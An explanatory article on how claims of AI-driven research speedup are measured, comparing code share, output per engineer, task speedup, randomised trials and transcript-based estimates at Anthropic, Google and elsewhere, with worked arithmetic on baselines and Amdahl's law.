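# Definitions of AI research speedup, and how the choice of metric changes the reported figure

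## What a claim of AI research speedup can refer to

AI research speedup is how much artificial intelligence speeds up the development of further artificial intelligence. Companies that build large AI models now use those models to write software, run experiments and analyse results, and some publish figures for how much this helps. Some of these figures are based on lines of code, some on hours, and others on comparisons of how quickly the models improve.

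Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published five such figures in 2026, and all five can be true because each measures something different. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing over 80% of the code added to the company's software as of May. The typical engineer was adding 8x as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. Research staff polled in March estimated their output at around 4x what it would have been without AI. Anthropic's figure for August, reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, is that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work. Also in August, the company said in its risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

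### The work of AI research and development

A large AI model gets its abilities from training, in which computers adjust billions of internal numbers until the model does well on many examples and practice tasks. AI research and development (R&D) is the search for better ways to train models, and the engineering needed to carry out that search. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results.

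Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics sooner if its practice problems came in order of difficulty. She first has to choose this idea over the dozen others on her list. Then she writes and debugs the code for a trial and assembles the problems. The trial needs specialised chips that other teams in the company also want, so it may have to wait in a queue. Once started, it may run for days. A large run uses many machines, and someone has to monitor it for failures. Finally, she judges from the results whether the improvement is real and whether it would hold in a much larger model.

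AI helps unevenly across this sequence. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue. However, Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), and sometimes beat human experts. A trial that occupies a thousand chips for three days will still take that long if AI writes the code, unless the code is more efficient.

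### From code to progress

Published figures attach to different points along a chain that starts with code and ends with the job of a researcher.

| Point in the chain | Measure | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Code share | The fraction of new code attributed to AI, given a rule for what counts as code and as AI-written |
| Code | Code output multiplier | Code produced per person now, divided by code produced per person in an earlier period |
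| Tasks | Task speedup | The time a task takes without AI, divided by the time it takes with AI |
| A researcher's whole output | Researcher uplift | The factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output, in coding and everything else |
| The pace of progress | Research progress multiplier | The pace of AI progress with AI assistance, divided by the pace the same organisation would have now without it |
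| The job | Replacement criterion | A yes-or-no test of whether AI could do the whole job of a specified kind of researcher |

A gain at one stage of research usually produces a smaller gain at the next. The amount of code can grow faster than the number of finished tasks, because someone still has to work out what the program should do, check it and repair it, and because a model may write three hundred lines where a person would have written eighty. Anthropic calls its 8x figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, and reports that human review became a new bottleneck as the volume of code grew.

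The next loss occurs because the tasks that AI speeds up fill only part of a researcher's week. By Amdahl's law, if a share *f* of the work goes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole goes 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times as fast. If a researcher spends 40 of every 100 hours coding and AI makes her coding ten times as fast, those 40 hours become 4, the 100 hours become 64, and she works about 1.6x as fast overall. Even if the coding took no time at all, she would work only 1.67x as fast.

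Task speedup also doesn't measure how much the extra tasks are worth. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of software errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The company gives this as an example of work that would not have happened otherwise. The task speedup is very large, but the contribution to research is only the value of the fixes. Anthropic presumably put that value well below four years of an engineer's time, since it had chosen not to spend that time on them.

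When individuals speed up, the organisation may speed up less, mostly because of constraints they share. If everyone designs experiments twice as fast but the number of chips stays the same, the queue for chips gets longer. Chan and colleagues say that limited computing power could dampen acceleration, as could the friction of fitting AI into existing ways of working. Anthropic describes something similar among its own staff, who, working with capable models, have produced far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

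Some evidence of the overall drop comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Employees who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated the staff ratings as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because individual improvement is not the same as acceleration of a whole company. The gap between 12 and 2 is therefore probably part exaggeration and part real loss between individual productivity and model improvement, but the size of each part can't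 be worked out from the two numbers alone.

The size of the loss depends on how much of the work AI leaves untouched, which is disputed. Anthropic argues that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight. On its account, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share were 5%, Amdahl's law would cap the speedup at 20x, compared with 1.67x for the researcher in the example above. But this argument applies only to human labour. Researchers would still have to wait for chips, and Anthropic grants that experiments use computing power even when they take almost no human time.

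Replacement differs somewhat from the rest of the chain, because a researcher is either replaced or not, while the pace of research can increase by degrees. AI could double the pace of progress while every researcher remained indispensable for some part of the work. METR (2026) made this point in May, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, objecting that the report's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. That possibility looked fairly concrete by autumn, when Anthropic staff told METR that AI was speeding up their research mainly by assisting people, with fully autonomous contributions still playing a smaller part.

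### Baselines and units

Every speedup compares one pace of research with another, called the baseline. The baseline can be the pace in a past period or the pace research would have today without AI.

An advantage of comparing against a past period is that records of it exist. Anthropic, for example, can divide the amount of code its engineers produce now by the amount they produced in 2024. But the ratio also reflects everything else that changed in between, such as hiring, chip purchases and team reorganisations. It also depends on the years chosen. Anthropic's page gives the baseline for its 8x figure as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another, although AI was already writing part of the code by 2025. When the comparison is of how fast models improve, the result is a rate ratio, which is the rate of improvement in a recent period divided by the rate in an earlier one, whatever the cause.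 METR's figure of about two is a rate ratio, and METR warns that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually low, which would make the recent rate look more impressive than it is.

The present without AI is the better comparison for measuring what AI contributes, because everything except AI stays fixed. It can only be observed through an experiment in which some people work without the tools. Anthropic's March poll instead asked staff to imagine the present without AI. This is hard to do well for someone who has stopped doing the work by hand, and one employee quoted by Anthropic had not personally written any code for about five months.

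Even with perfect information, comparing with no AI and comparing with an earlier period would give different speedups. If AI made a laboratory's research 1.25x as fast in 2025 and 2x as fast in 2026, both compared with no AI, the 2026 speedup would be only 1.6x compared with 2025, because AI was already helping that year. This accounts for part of the gap between the staff's 12x and METR's 2x. The staff compared their work with a world without AI, whereas METR compared October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when people at Anthropic were already using Claude.

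Units are a simpler source of confusion, because the same result can be expressed in several ways. A researcher who finishes a ten-hour task in five hours has spent "50% less time" and worked "2x as fast", or "100% faster". The speedup is 1 divided by the fraction of the original time that remains, and the percentage faster is the speedup minus 1, multiplied by 100.

| Less time | Speedup | Faster by |
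|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25x | 25% |
| 50% | 2x | 100% |
| 75% | 4x | 300% |
| 90% | 10x | 900% |

A small increase in the percentage of time saved can mean a large increase in the speedup multiple. Going from 75% to 90% less time raises the speedup from 4x to 10x. When the multiple refers to the pace of progress, 2x means that a laboratory makes in one year the progress that used to take it two. Shares, such as AI writing 80% of the code or leading 26% of the work, do not fit in this table because they describe how people and machines divided the work at one moment. Converting a share into a speedup requires knowing how much work got done and how much would have got done without AI.

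### Who uses the figures

Speedup claims are used most directly in developers' safety frameworks, the policies in which AI companies say what precautions they will take as their models grow more capable. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, covers acceleration of research among other things. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, went further in a comment reproduced in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been passed. Whether a speedup falls just below or just above a threshold can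 therefore have practical consequences.

Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers may also need such data to decide what companies must report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research, and where to set regulatory thresholds. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the speed of progress determines how quickly the risks grow, and that outsiders can hardly see how fast progress is because most of the research happens inside the companies.

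Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi also quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's automation data to forecast that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Such a forecast depends on what the company meant by "leads". The figures also matter to investors, since Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public in late November 2026. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* describes the offering as possibly the largest ever. Investors may see a high multiplier as a competitive advantage, while safety reviewers may see it as a warning.

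### Five questions for any figure

1. What does the figure count? Lines of code, hours on a task, a person's whole output, the improvement of models and the ability to do a job are separate quantities, and a large number for one is compatible with a small number for another.

2. Against which baseline? "Twice as fast" needs an ending, either "as in 2024" or "as we would be today without AI". If the baseline is a past period, it helps to know whether that period was typical and how much AI was already in use.

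3. Over whose work? The March poll covered 130 people from Anthropic's research teams, and the 12x came from users of its most capable internal model, who may well be the people it helps most. METR's estimate concerns the whole company's models, but only their improvement on well-specified tasks.

4. How much of the change does it credit to AI? A comparison with the past gives AI no particular share of the credit until someone argues for one. METR attributed most of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, with considerable uncertainty, and thought that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

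5. Who measured it, and what could they show? Most of the figures above are a developer's account of itself. METR reached its own conclusions with access to internal data, but Anthropic held the right to redact non-public information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that the company removed a majority of the evidence they had found most informative, so readers can see the estimate and only some of the grounds for it.

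## Counting the code that AI writes

Code share and the code output multiplier both come from a company's own records. Programmers keep their work in systems that log every change and its author, so a company can count its code without interviewing anyone or running an experiment. It still has to decide which code to include, what unit to count in, and when to attribute a line to AI. These decisions can produce very different figures for the same month of work.

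### Which code to include

Code can go through several stages. An AI tool suggests some lines, and the programmer accepts a few of them. She saves related changes together as a commit. When the work is ready, she opens a pull request, a proposal for others to review, and after approval she merges the changes into the team's shared code. The team may later package that code as a release with a version number. A lot of code never gets that far, such as a script that a researcher writes to draw a single graph, runs once and never opens again.

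Counting every suggestion would credit AI with lines that people threw away, while counting only merged code leaves out throwaway scripts, which take very little effort to make with AI. For May 2026, Anthropic attributed over 80% of the lines it merged to production to Claude. Its leaders have also estimated that Claude writes "90% or more" of the company's code when scripts and experimental code are included. Anthropic says in a footnote that the 80% is also conservative because its attribution system misses some of Claude's lines and because the unattributed lines include code that ordinary software generated automatically. Engineers therefore typed at most a fifth of the merged lines by hand. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives both figures, but it puts the leaders' estimate in the headline and the measured share further down.

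The choice of which code to count made a larger difference in 2025. That March, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later he told an interviewer that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it was true on many teams, "not uniformly". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes the claim and puts the company-wide average at about 50% of merged lines, with only a minority of teams reaching 90%. If the count included every useful script, even those that ran once, the share would probably have been closer to 90% than to 50%.

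These were an outsider's rough estimates, based on public remarks and private conversations with employees. Still, they show that one company could truthfully have reported either half or nearly all of its code as AI-written, depending on how it counted scripts. Redwood Research thought most listeners would assume the number referred to merged lines, and asked Anthropic to publish an official number and explain its method. The June 2026 footnote includes part of that explanation, but not how the attribution system works.

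Redwood Research also excluded code that models write during their own training and code that serves as training data. A company that trains coding models could raise its reported share of AI-written code by counting both, without any change in how its engineers work.

### Units and attribution

Most published figures for the share of code that AI writes are measured in lines or given without a unit. Counting lines gives a closing bracket on its own line the same weight as a difficult formula. Counting characters gives longer lines more weight and can divide credit for a line that a person began and AI finished. Counting pull requests gives a one-line correction the same weight as a thousand-line feature.

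AI's share of the code depends on the unit counted, because AI's contributions tend to differ in size from people's. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a business software company that labels the pull requests it attributes to AI. After the company began pushing for AI use in mid-2025, the median labeled pull request changed 66 lines and the median unlabeled one changed 41. If the averages had the same ratio, AI that wrote half of the pull requests would write about 62% of the lines.

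Attribution is harder because people and AI often write the same code together. An engineer may accept forty suggested lines, rewrite fifteen and delete ten. Logs from the AI tool record what it wrote, but not always how much of it was kept. A label on a pull request treats all of the code as AI-written or none of it. He et al. could not see how the company attached its labels, so they used tool logs to establish when each developer began using AI.

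Outsiders have to look for visible traces of AI use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects from 224 organisations and reports such traces in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period. Its detection methods matched nothing in early 2024, before tools that write code on their own were in use, which suggests few false positives. But they miss AI code that leaves no recognisable trace, so 17% is a minimum. At the company in He and colleagues' study, about 90% of pull requests carried the AI label by April 2026. The two populations differ too much for a direct comparison, but an outsider who counted only traces could easily miss most of the AI code in a project.

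Google has published less about its method than Anthropic has. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on an October 2024 earnings call that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code (Fortune, 2024). In April 2026, *Cloud Next ‘26* (Pichai, 2026) put the share at 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn. Pichai describes the 75% as "AI-generated and approved by engineers", which seems to exclude suggestions that engineers rejected. He doesn't specify a unit or a rule for crediting code to AI. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* presents the three figures as one rising series, which is reasonable only if Google counted the same way each time.

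### Why a share is not a speedup

Suppose people used to write all of a company's code. They now write *h* times as much as before, and AI writes a share *s* of the new total. People therefore write 1 − *s* of the total, so the total is *h* / (1 − *s*) times the old amount.

If AI writes 80% of the code and people write as much as they used to, total output is 1 / 0.2, or five times the old level. If people now write only a fifth as much, total output is 0.2 / 0.2, or unchanged, because AI has only replaced code that people used to write.

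| AI's share | Output if people write as much as before | If they write half as much | If they write a fifth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3x | 0.7x | 0.3x |
| 50% | 2x | 1x | 0.4x |
| 75% | 4x | 2x | 0.8x |
| 80% | 5x | 2.5x | 1x |
| 90% | 10x | 5x | 2x |

The company that He and colleagues studied is very close to the bottom right of this table. Its active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09x increase. About 90% of the April 2026 pull requests carried the AI label, which leaves roughly 4.4 a month without it, a fifth of the early 2025 average. A reader who knew only the 90% figure might have guessed that output had grown tenfold.

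The same arithmetic helps with a disagreement in the comments on Redwood Research's post. Redwood Research had guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of low-value code. A commenter, Egg Syntax, replied that good organisations hold developers responsible for the quality of what they submit. The commenter argued that the gain could be below 2x only if the quality of committed code had fallen a long way, and would have been surprised by anything under 4x. However, the gain could be below 2x without any fall in quality. If engineers write a fifth as much code themselves as they did before, a 90% AI share means only twice as much code in total, and coding is only part of their job. Redwood Research's guess could therefore have been right for a reason the post didn't give, though the 90%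 share alone could not show that it was.

When AI writes nearly all of the code, small errors in measuring its share cause large errors in the implied increase in output. If people write as much code as before, an AI share of 90% implies ten times the old output and 95% implies twenty times, so misattributing five percent of the code can double the estimate. Once the share reaches 100%, it can't rise further, however much faster the work becomes.

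Google no longer seems to find the share of code written by AI very informative. In October 2026, Pichai called the 75% figure "like meaningless" because AI by then influenced every part of the code, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. He pointed instead to the four weeks after the company launched its Argon model, when engineers submitted 30% more changes and had to reverse about a third fewer. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* cautions that these figures can't show how much of the improvement came from AI or whether it will last.

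### Anthropic's output per engineer

The code output multiplier avoids the ceiling by comparing amounts of code directly. Anthropic's 8x figure compares merged lines of code per engineer with the 2024 level. According to the company, output per engineer was flat from 2021 through 2024, so using any of those years as the baseline would give about the same result. Including 2025 would raise the baseline, because output had already begun to climb by then.

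Most of the growth came within half a year, when output per person more than tripled. In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR puts output per person at 2.5x the baseline in the fourth quarter of 2025, 5.8x in the first quarter of 2026 and 8x in the second.

The multiplier and the share can be checked against each other. If output is 8 times what it was and exactly 80% of it is Claude's, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times what an engineer used to merge. It is hard to believe that engineers type more than before while directing Claude to do most of the work. If they write half as much as they did, Claude's true share is about 94%. The most likely explanation for the 1.6 figure is the one in Anthropic's footnote, that the uncredited lines include some that Claude wrote and some that no one typed.

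The average also depends on how many people are counted. Anthropic counts anyone who authored a change in the previous twelve months as an active contributor. If sales staff began writing small programs with Claude, they would lower the average unless they wrote more code than the typical contributor. If occasional programmers stopped contributing, the average would rise with no change in anyone's productivity. Kwa considers this second case unlikely.

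Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one motive for inflating the count. The overstatement the company warns of can still come from code that uses more lines than it needs, or from code that works but has little value.

### Padding and low-value code

The available estimate of padding is rough. It comes from METR's randomised trial of early 2025, in which open-source developers did some tasks with AI and others without. Among the ten developers who had tasks of both kinds, completed work added on average between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a central value, which he calls sketchy. Dividing Anthropic's 8x by 1.22, 1.83 and 2.57 to remove the padding gives 6.6x, 4.4x and 3.1x.

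Results from ten people using older models are weak evidence about Anthropic in 2026, and some of the extra lines may have been useful, such as additional tests. Kwa doubts that padding inflates the 8x figure by more than about a factor of two. AI was already writing most of the code when output stood at 2.5x, so much of the padding should have been in the count by then. Newer models don't seem much wordier to him than older ones, so padding would not explain most of the later rise to 8x. But he adds that if AI becomes so fast that researchers stop reading the code, they may also stop noticing when it bloats.

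Low-value code is a separate problem because the extra lines do something new. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one check. People would rarely have written these by hand, but they are still worth something, or nobody would request them. Kwa reasons that AI makes most people less than 25 times as fast at producing this kind of code. If a tool would take an hour by hand and takes two and a half minutes with AI, a sensible researcher asks for it only if it is worth at least two and a half minutes of her other work. Its value could therefore be as low as about 4% of an hour of ordinary coding. The argument depends on researchers spending their time sensibly, and Kwa admits that some may write more code simply because coding with AI is fun.

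Estimating how much work each change represents can reduce the effect of padding. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, tried this on the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It asked three AI models how many hours an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each merged pull request, and told them to judge difficulty as well as size. Among 41 core contributors, 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained work estimated at more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier.

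These estimates are noisy. The models agreed closely on which changes were larger, but for the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI also treats the hours as an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or chosen a simpler design rather than spend 24 hours on that day's output. The method can correct for wordy code, but it still counts the full estimated hours for work that was hardly worth doing.

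### From lines to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is a larger study that follows code through to release. It combines public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's internal data on who used AI tools, and covers more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026. The study matches each developer who adopted a tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier. Comparing people in the same year would have been less reliable, since many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately.

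The AI coding tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that edit code alongside the developer; and agents that complete assignments on their own. Commits rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% with the second generation added, and by 180% with all three. For developers using all three, the increase shrank at almost every stage after commits.

| What was counted | Output after adoption |
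|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

A company could describe the same developers as seventeen times or 1.3 times as productive, depending on which stage of their work it counted. Demirer and colleagues attribute the lower figure to work that people still had to do, such as reviewing code and preparing it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which measures how easily more of one makes up for less of the other. At a value this low, extra code adds little to what gets released unless people can also do more of the work that follows.

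In a count of releases, one with ten new features counts the same as one with a single new feature, so the extra code might have gone into larger releases. Demirer and colleagues used data from four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, to see whether users benefited. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after launch had not. The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or users had not found them yet. They also note that the data leave out most software made for use inside companies, which is where AI developers do much of their coding.

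Developers in the study chose when to adopt AI, and a developer may adopt a tool just as a busy project begins. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI, and found no difference in trend between adopters and their matches before adoption.

A study by He and colleagues examines a company that made a code count its official target. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer reached 2.09x in the tenth month after the announcement.

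The 2.09x figure also includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company in the meantime. To isolate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, then subtracted the change among developers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is 1.46x. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, gave average effects of about 1.14x and 1.18x, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods attribute too much of the growth in early 2026 to other changes at the company, but the size of AI's effect remains uncertain.

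The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which is evidence against engineers splitting their work into smaller pieces to reach such a target. At the level of AI use in April 2026, the estimated increase was about 2.2x in lines and 1.8x in pull requests. Demirer and colleagues found a far larger gap between the two on GitHub, so lines don't convert into finished work at a fixed rate. We therefore can't use the ratio from either study to convert Anthropic's 8x into pull requests or releases.

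The company also merged code after less human checking. Each reviewer's load doubled, the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the reviewing. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. However, this measure misses defects that stay in the code and code that will be hard to maintain.

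## Measuring the time AI saves on tasks

Task speedup avoids one problem with counting code, since padding a program with needless lines doesn't shorten the task. But measuring it requires knowing how long the same task takes with and without AI, and someone who has just done the task with AI can't do it afresh by hand. The time without AI has to come from similar tasks, an AI model's estimate or the person's own guess.

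AI speeds up some tasks far more than others, and people take on different work once they have it. Even if every task were timed perfectly, the speedup for a whole week would still depend on which tasks go into the average and how much each one counts.

### Averaging over a week of work

Suppose a researcher without AI works 40 hours a week, spending 30 on hard work, such as finding out why a training run failed, and 10 on easy work, such as drawing charts. AI then makes the hard work 1.25x as fast and the easy work 10x as fast, but she still spends the same number of hours on each.

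| Work | Old week, without AI | Old week's tasks, redone with AI | New week, with AI | New week's tasks, if done without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 30 hours | 24 hours | 30 hours | 37.5 hours |
| Easy | 10 hours | 1 hour | 10 hours | 100 hours |
| Total | 40 hours | 25 hours | 40 hours | 137.5 hours |

Redoing the old week's tasks with AI takes her 25 hours instead of 40, a speedup of 1.6x. The new week's tasks take her 40 hours with AI and would take 137.5 without it, a speedup of 3.4x. The plain mean of 1.25x and 10x is 5.6x.

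The 1.6x figure is how much faster she can do the work she used to do. The 3.4x figure is how many times as long her present work would take if she had to finish all of it without AI tools. The 5.6x figure is the average speedup per type of work. It gives charts and failed training runs equal weight, although charts take only a quarter of her time, so it doesn't match the speedup of either her old or her present work.

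The 3.4x is much higher than the 1.6x because it includes work she would never have done by hand. If a chart takes an hour without AI, she used to make 10 a week and now makes 100. The 3.4x counts each of the 90 extra charts as a full hour of work, though none of them was worth an hour to her before. If the extra charts were worthless, her week's output would equal 47.5 hours of work without AI, and the real gain would be 1.2x.

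A sensible researcher would do better than that, because she could always use AI to do 1.6 times as much of everything. If she chooses to make 100 charts instead, that choice must be worth at least as much to her. Her gain also can't exceed 3.4x, because she could produce exactly the same work without AI in 137.5 hours. If twice as much of everything is worth twice as much, the value of her work has therefore risen by a factor of between 1.6 and 3.4.

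Better AI can greatly widen this range. If making charts became 100x as fast and nothing else changed, the speedup on the old week's tasks would be 1.66x, barely more than before. The speedup on the new week's tasks, compared with doing them all by hand, would be 26x.

### Randomised trials

A randomised trial estimates how long tasks would have taken without AI by using similar tasks done without it, and chooses at random which tasks people do with AI. METR's trial of early 2025, which also supplied the estimate of padding, had 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes the procedure. Each developer chose tasks from their own to-do list, split large projects into pieces of an hour or two, and estimated how long each piece would take with and without AI. Random assignment then determined whether they could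 use AI on it. They recorded their screens and reported the time they had spent. Because they made their estimates before learning the assignment, METR could use those estimates to adjust for differences in difficulty between tasks.

The trial covered 246 tasks. When the developers could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19% longer with AI, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts had also predicted a saving, of 39% among economists and 38% among machine learning specialists.

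The slowdown is of limited relevance today because it was measured with tools that are now several generations old and developers who knew their code unusually well. The gap between belief and measurement is more relevant, because the developers had just done the tasks themselves and still thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) published the raw results but warned that they were an unreliable guide to the effect of current tools. The table shows the results of both trials converted into task speedups, with 95% confidence intervals for the measured ones.

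| Group | Change in time with AI | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, as the developers forecast | 24% less | 1.32x |
| Early 2025, as they believed afterwards | 20% less | 1.25x |
| Early 2025, as METR measured | 19% more | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% less | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% less | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) |

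Both results from the second trial are consistent with AI making no difference, but METR thinks both probably understate the speedup, because the trial tended to miss the developers and tasks that AI helps most. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty, in case he had to do them without it.

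Leaving out a single task on which AI saves a lot of time can eliminate the measured speedup. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and one task that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. The whole list takes 36 hours without AI and 18 with it, a 2x speedup. If the developer leaves the long task out of the trial, the remaining eight take 16 hours either way, and the trial measures no speedup.

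Developers also left some of the tasks they submitted unfinished. They were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. If the unfinished tasks were the longest, the average time without AI is too low because it includes only the shorter tasks.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may explain some of the reluctance, though interviews suggested that higher expectations of AI were the main cause. METR considers the results a likely lower bound and notes that the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks. That limits the bias, but by less if the missing tasks are the ones with tenfold savings. The missing developers are also the heaviest users of AI, so they probably most resemble the staff of an AI company.

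Developers who worked on something unrelated while an AI agent ran found it hard to say how long the original task had taken them. Some also wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so the quality of the work could differ. Comparing hours alone understates the benefit of AI when it leads to more thorough work and overstates it when it leads to sloppier work.

METR is considering several changes to its experiments, each with a drawback. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to comply. Assigning everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from holding work back, but the tasks would be less realistic than ones they chose themselves. Randomising by developer, so that each person works either always or never with AI, would solve part of the task selection problem. But it would drive away even more of the developers who refuse to work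 without AI, and make a real effect harder to detect.

### Estimating time from transcripts

Transcripts of work people have already done with AI are much easier to collect, and nobody has to give up their tools. METR tried this with 5,305 transcripts that seven of its own technical staff produced in January 2026 using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

One AI model condensed the long transcripts but kept the code changes. A second model then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the same successful results without AI. Its instructions excluded failed or abandoned work, setting up AI agents, and fixing trivial bugs that the AI had introduced. The study measured time with AI by dividing each day into ten-minute windows and counting every window in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if several sessions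 were running.

Dividing the first time by the second gave speedups of about 1.5x to 13x for the seven people. METR calls these figures a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive the people were, and gives two kinds of reasons.

A model's estimate of how long work would take without AI can be too high. METR compared its model's estimates with 34 made by people. The model's were usually within a factor of two or three of the people's, but most were too long. The model estimated the time for a generic experienced engineer, whereas staff tend to do work they are especially good at. It also assessed each transcript separately, so it could count the same work twice if a person abandoned one session and started again in another. When METR asked several staff members how much faster Claude Code had made their work on particular days, they all gave lower figures than the transcript-based estimates.

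The other reasons would apply even if the time estimates were perfect. People use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, like the extra charts in the example. METR checked eight of one staff member's pull requests and found that about three and a half would not have happened without AI. Those made up 47% of the estimated time that all eight would have taken without AI. If that work had no value, this person's speedup on the eight requests would overstate the gain by a factor of almost two.

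Transcripts also leave out everything people do without AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with Claude Code, at a 4x speedup, and four hours in meetings, and puts her overall speedup at 2.5x. This figure is based on how she divides her day now that she has AI. Her four hours of coding would take 16 hours by hand, so with the meetings she does 20 hours of work in eight. If she had instead split her day equally before she had AI, her four hours of coding would shrink to one and her eight-hour day to five, a speedup of 1.6x. The correction for meetings therefore has the same averaging problem as the original figure.

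METR calls the bound soft because someone could in principle save even more time on work that Claude Code's transcripts don't cover, such as asking a chatbot questions. METR thinks this is unlikely for these seven people.

The person with the highest speedup also ran the most agents at once, at least 2.3 on average, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Working in parallel can save time even when AI is no quicker than a person at any single task. If a person and an agent would each need an hour per task, three agents running at once would finish three tasks in one hour, while a person would need three. METR's 2025 trial had developers work on one task at a time, so it could not have measured this gain. The additional tasks may matter less than the first one, though, and seven people are too few to show that running more agents caused the higher speedup.

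Parallel work seems to be far more common at Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the company's agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. This ratio doesn't measure how much an agent gets done in an hour, so it doesn't mean that staff were six or seven times as productive. Working with so many agents also makes the time employees spend harder to measure. METR's method leaves out any ten-minute window in which a person only reads what the agents have produced, and Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all of their agents' output. A company that applied METR's method to such staff could easily undercount the time they spend and so exaggerate the speedup.

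### Surveys of speed and value

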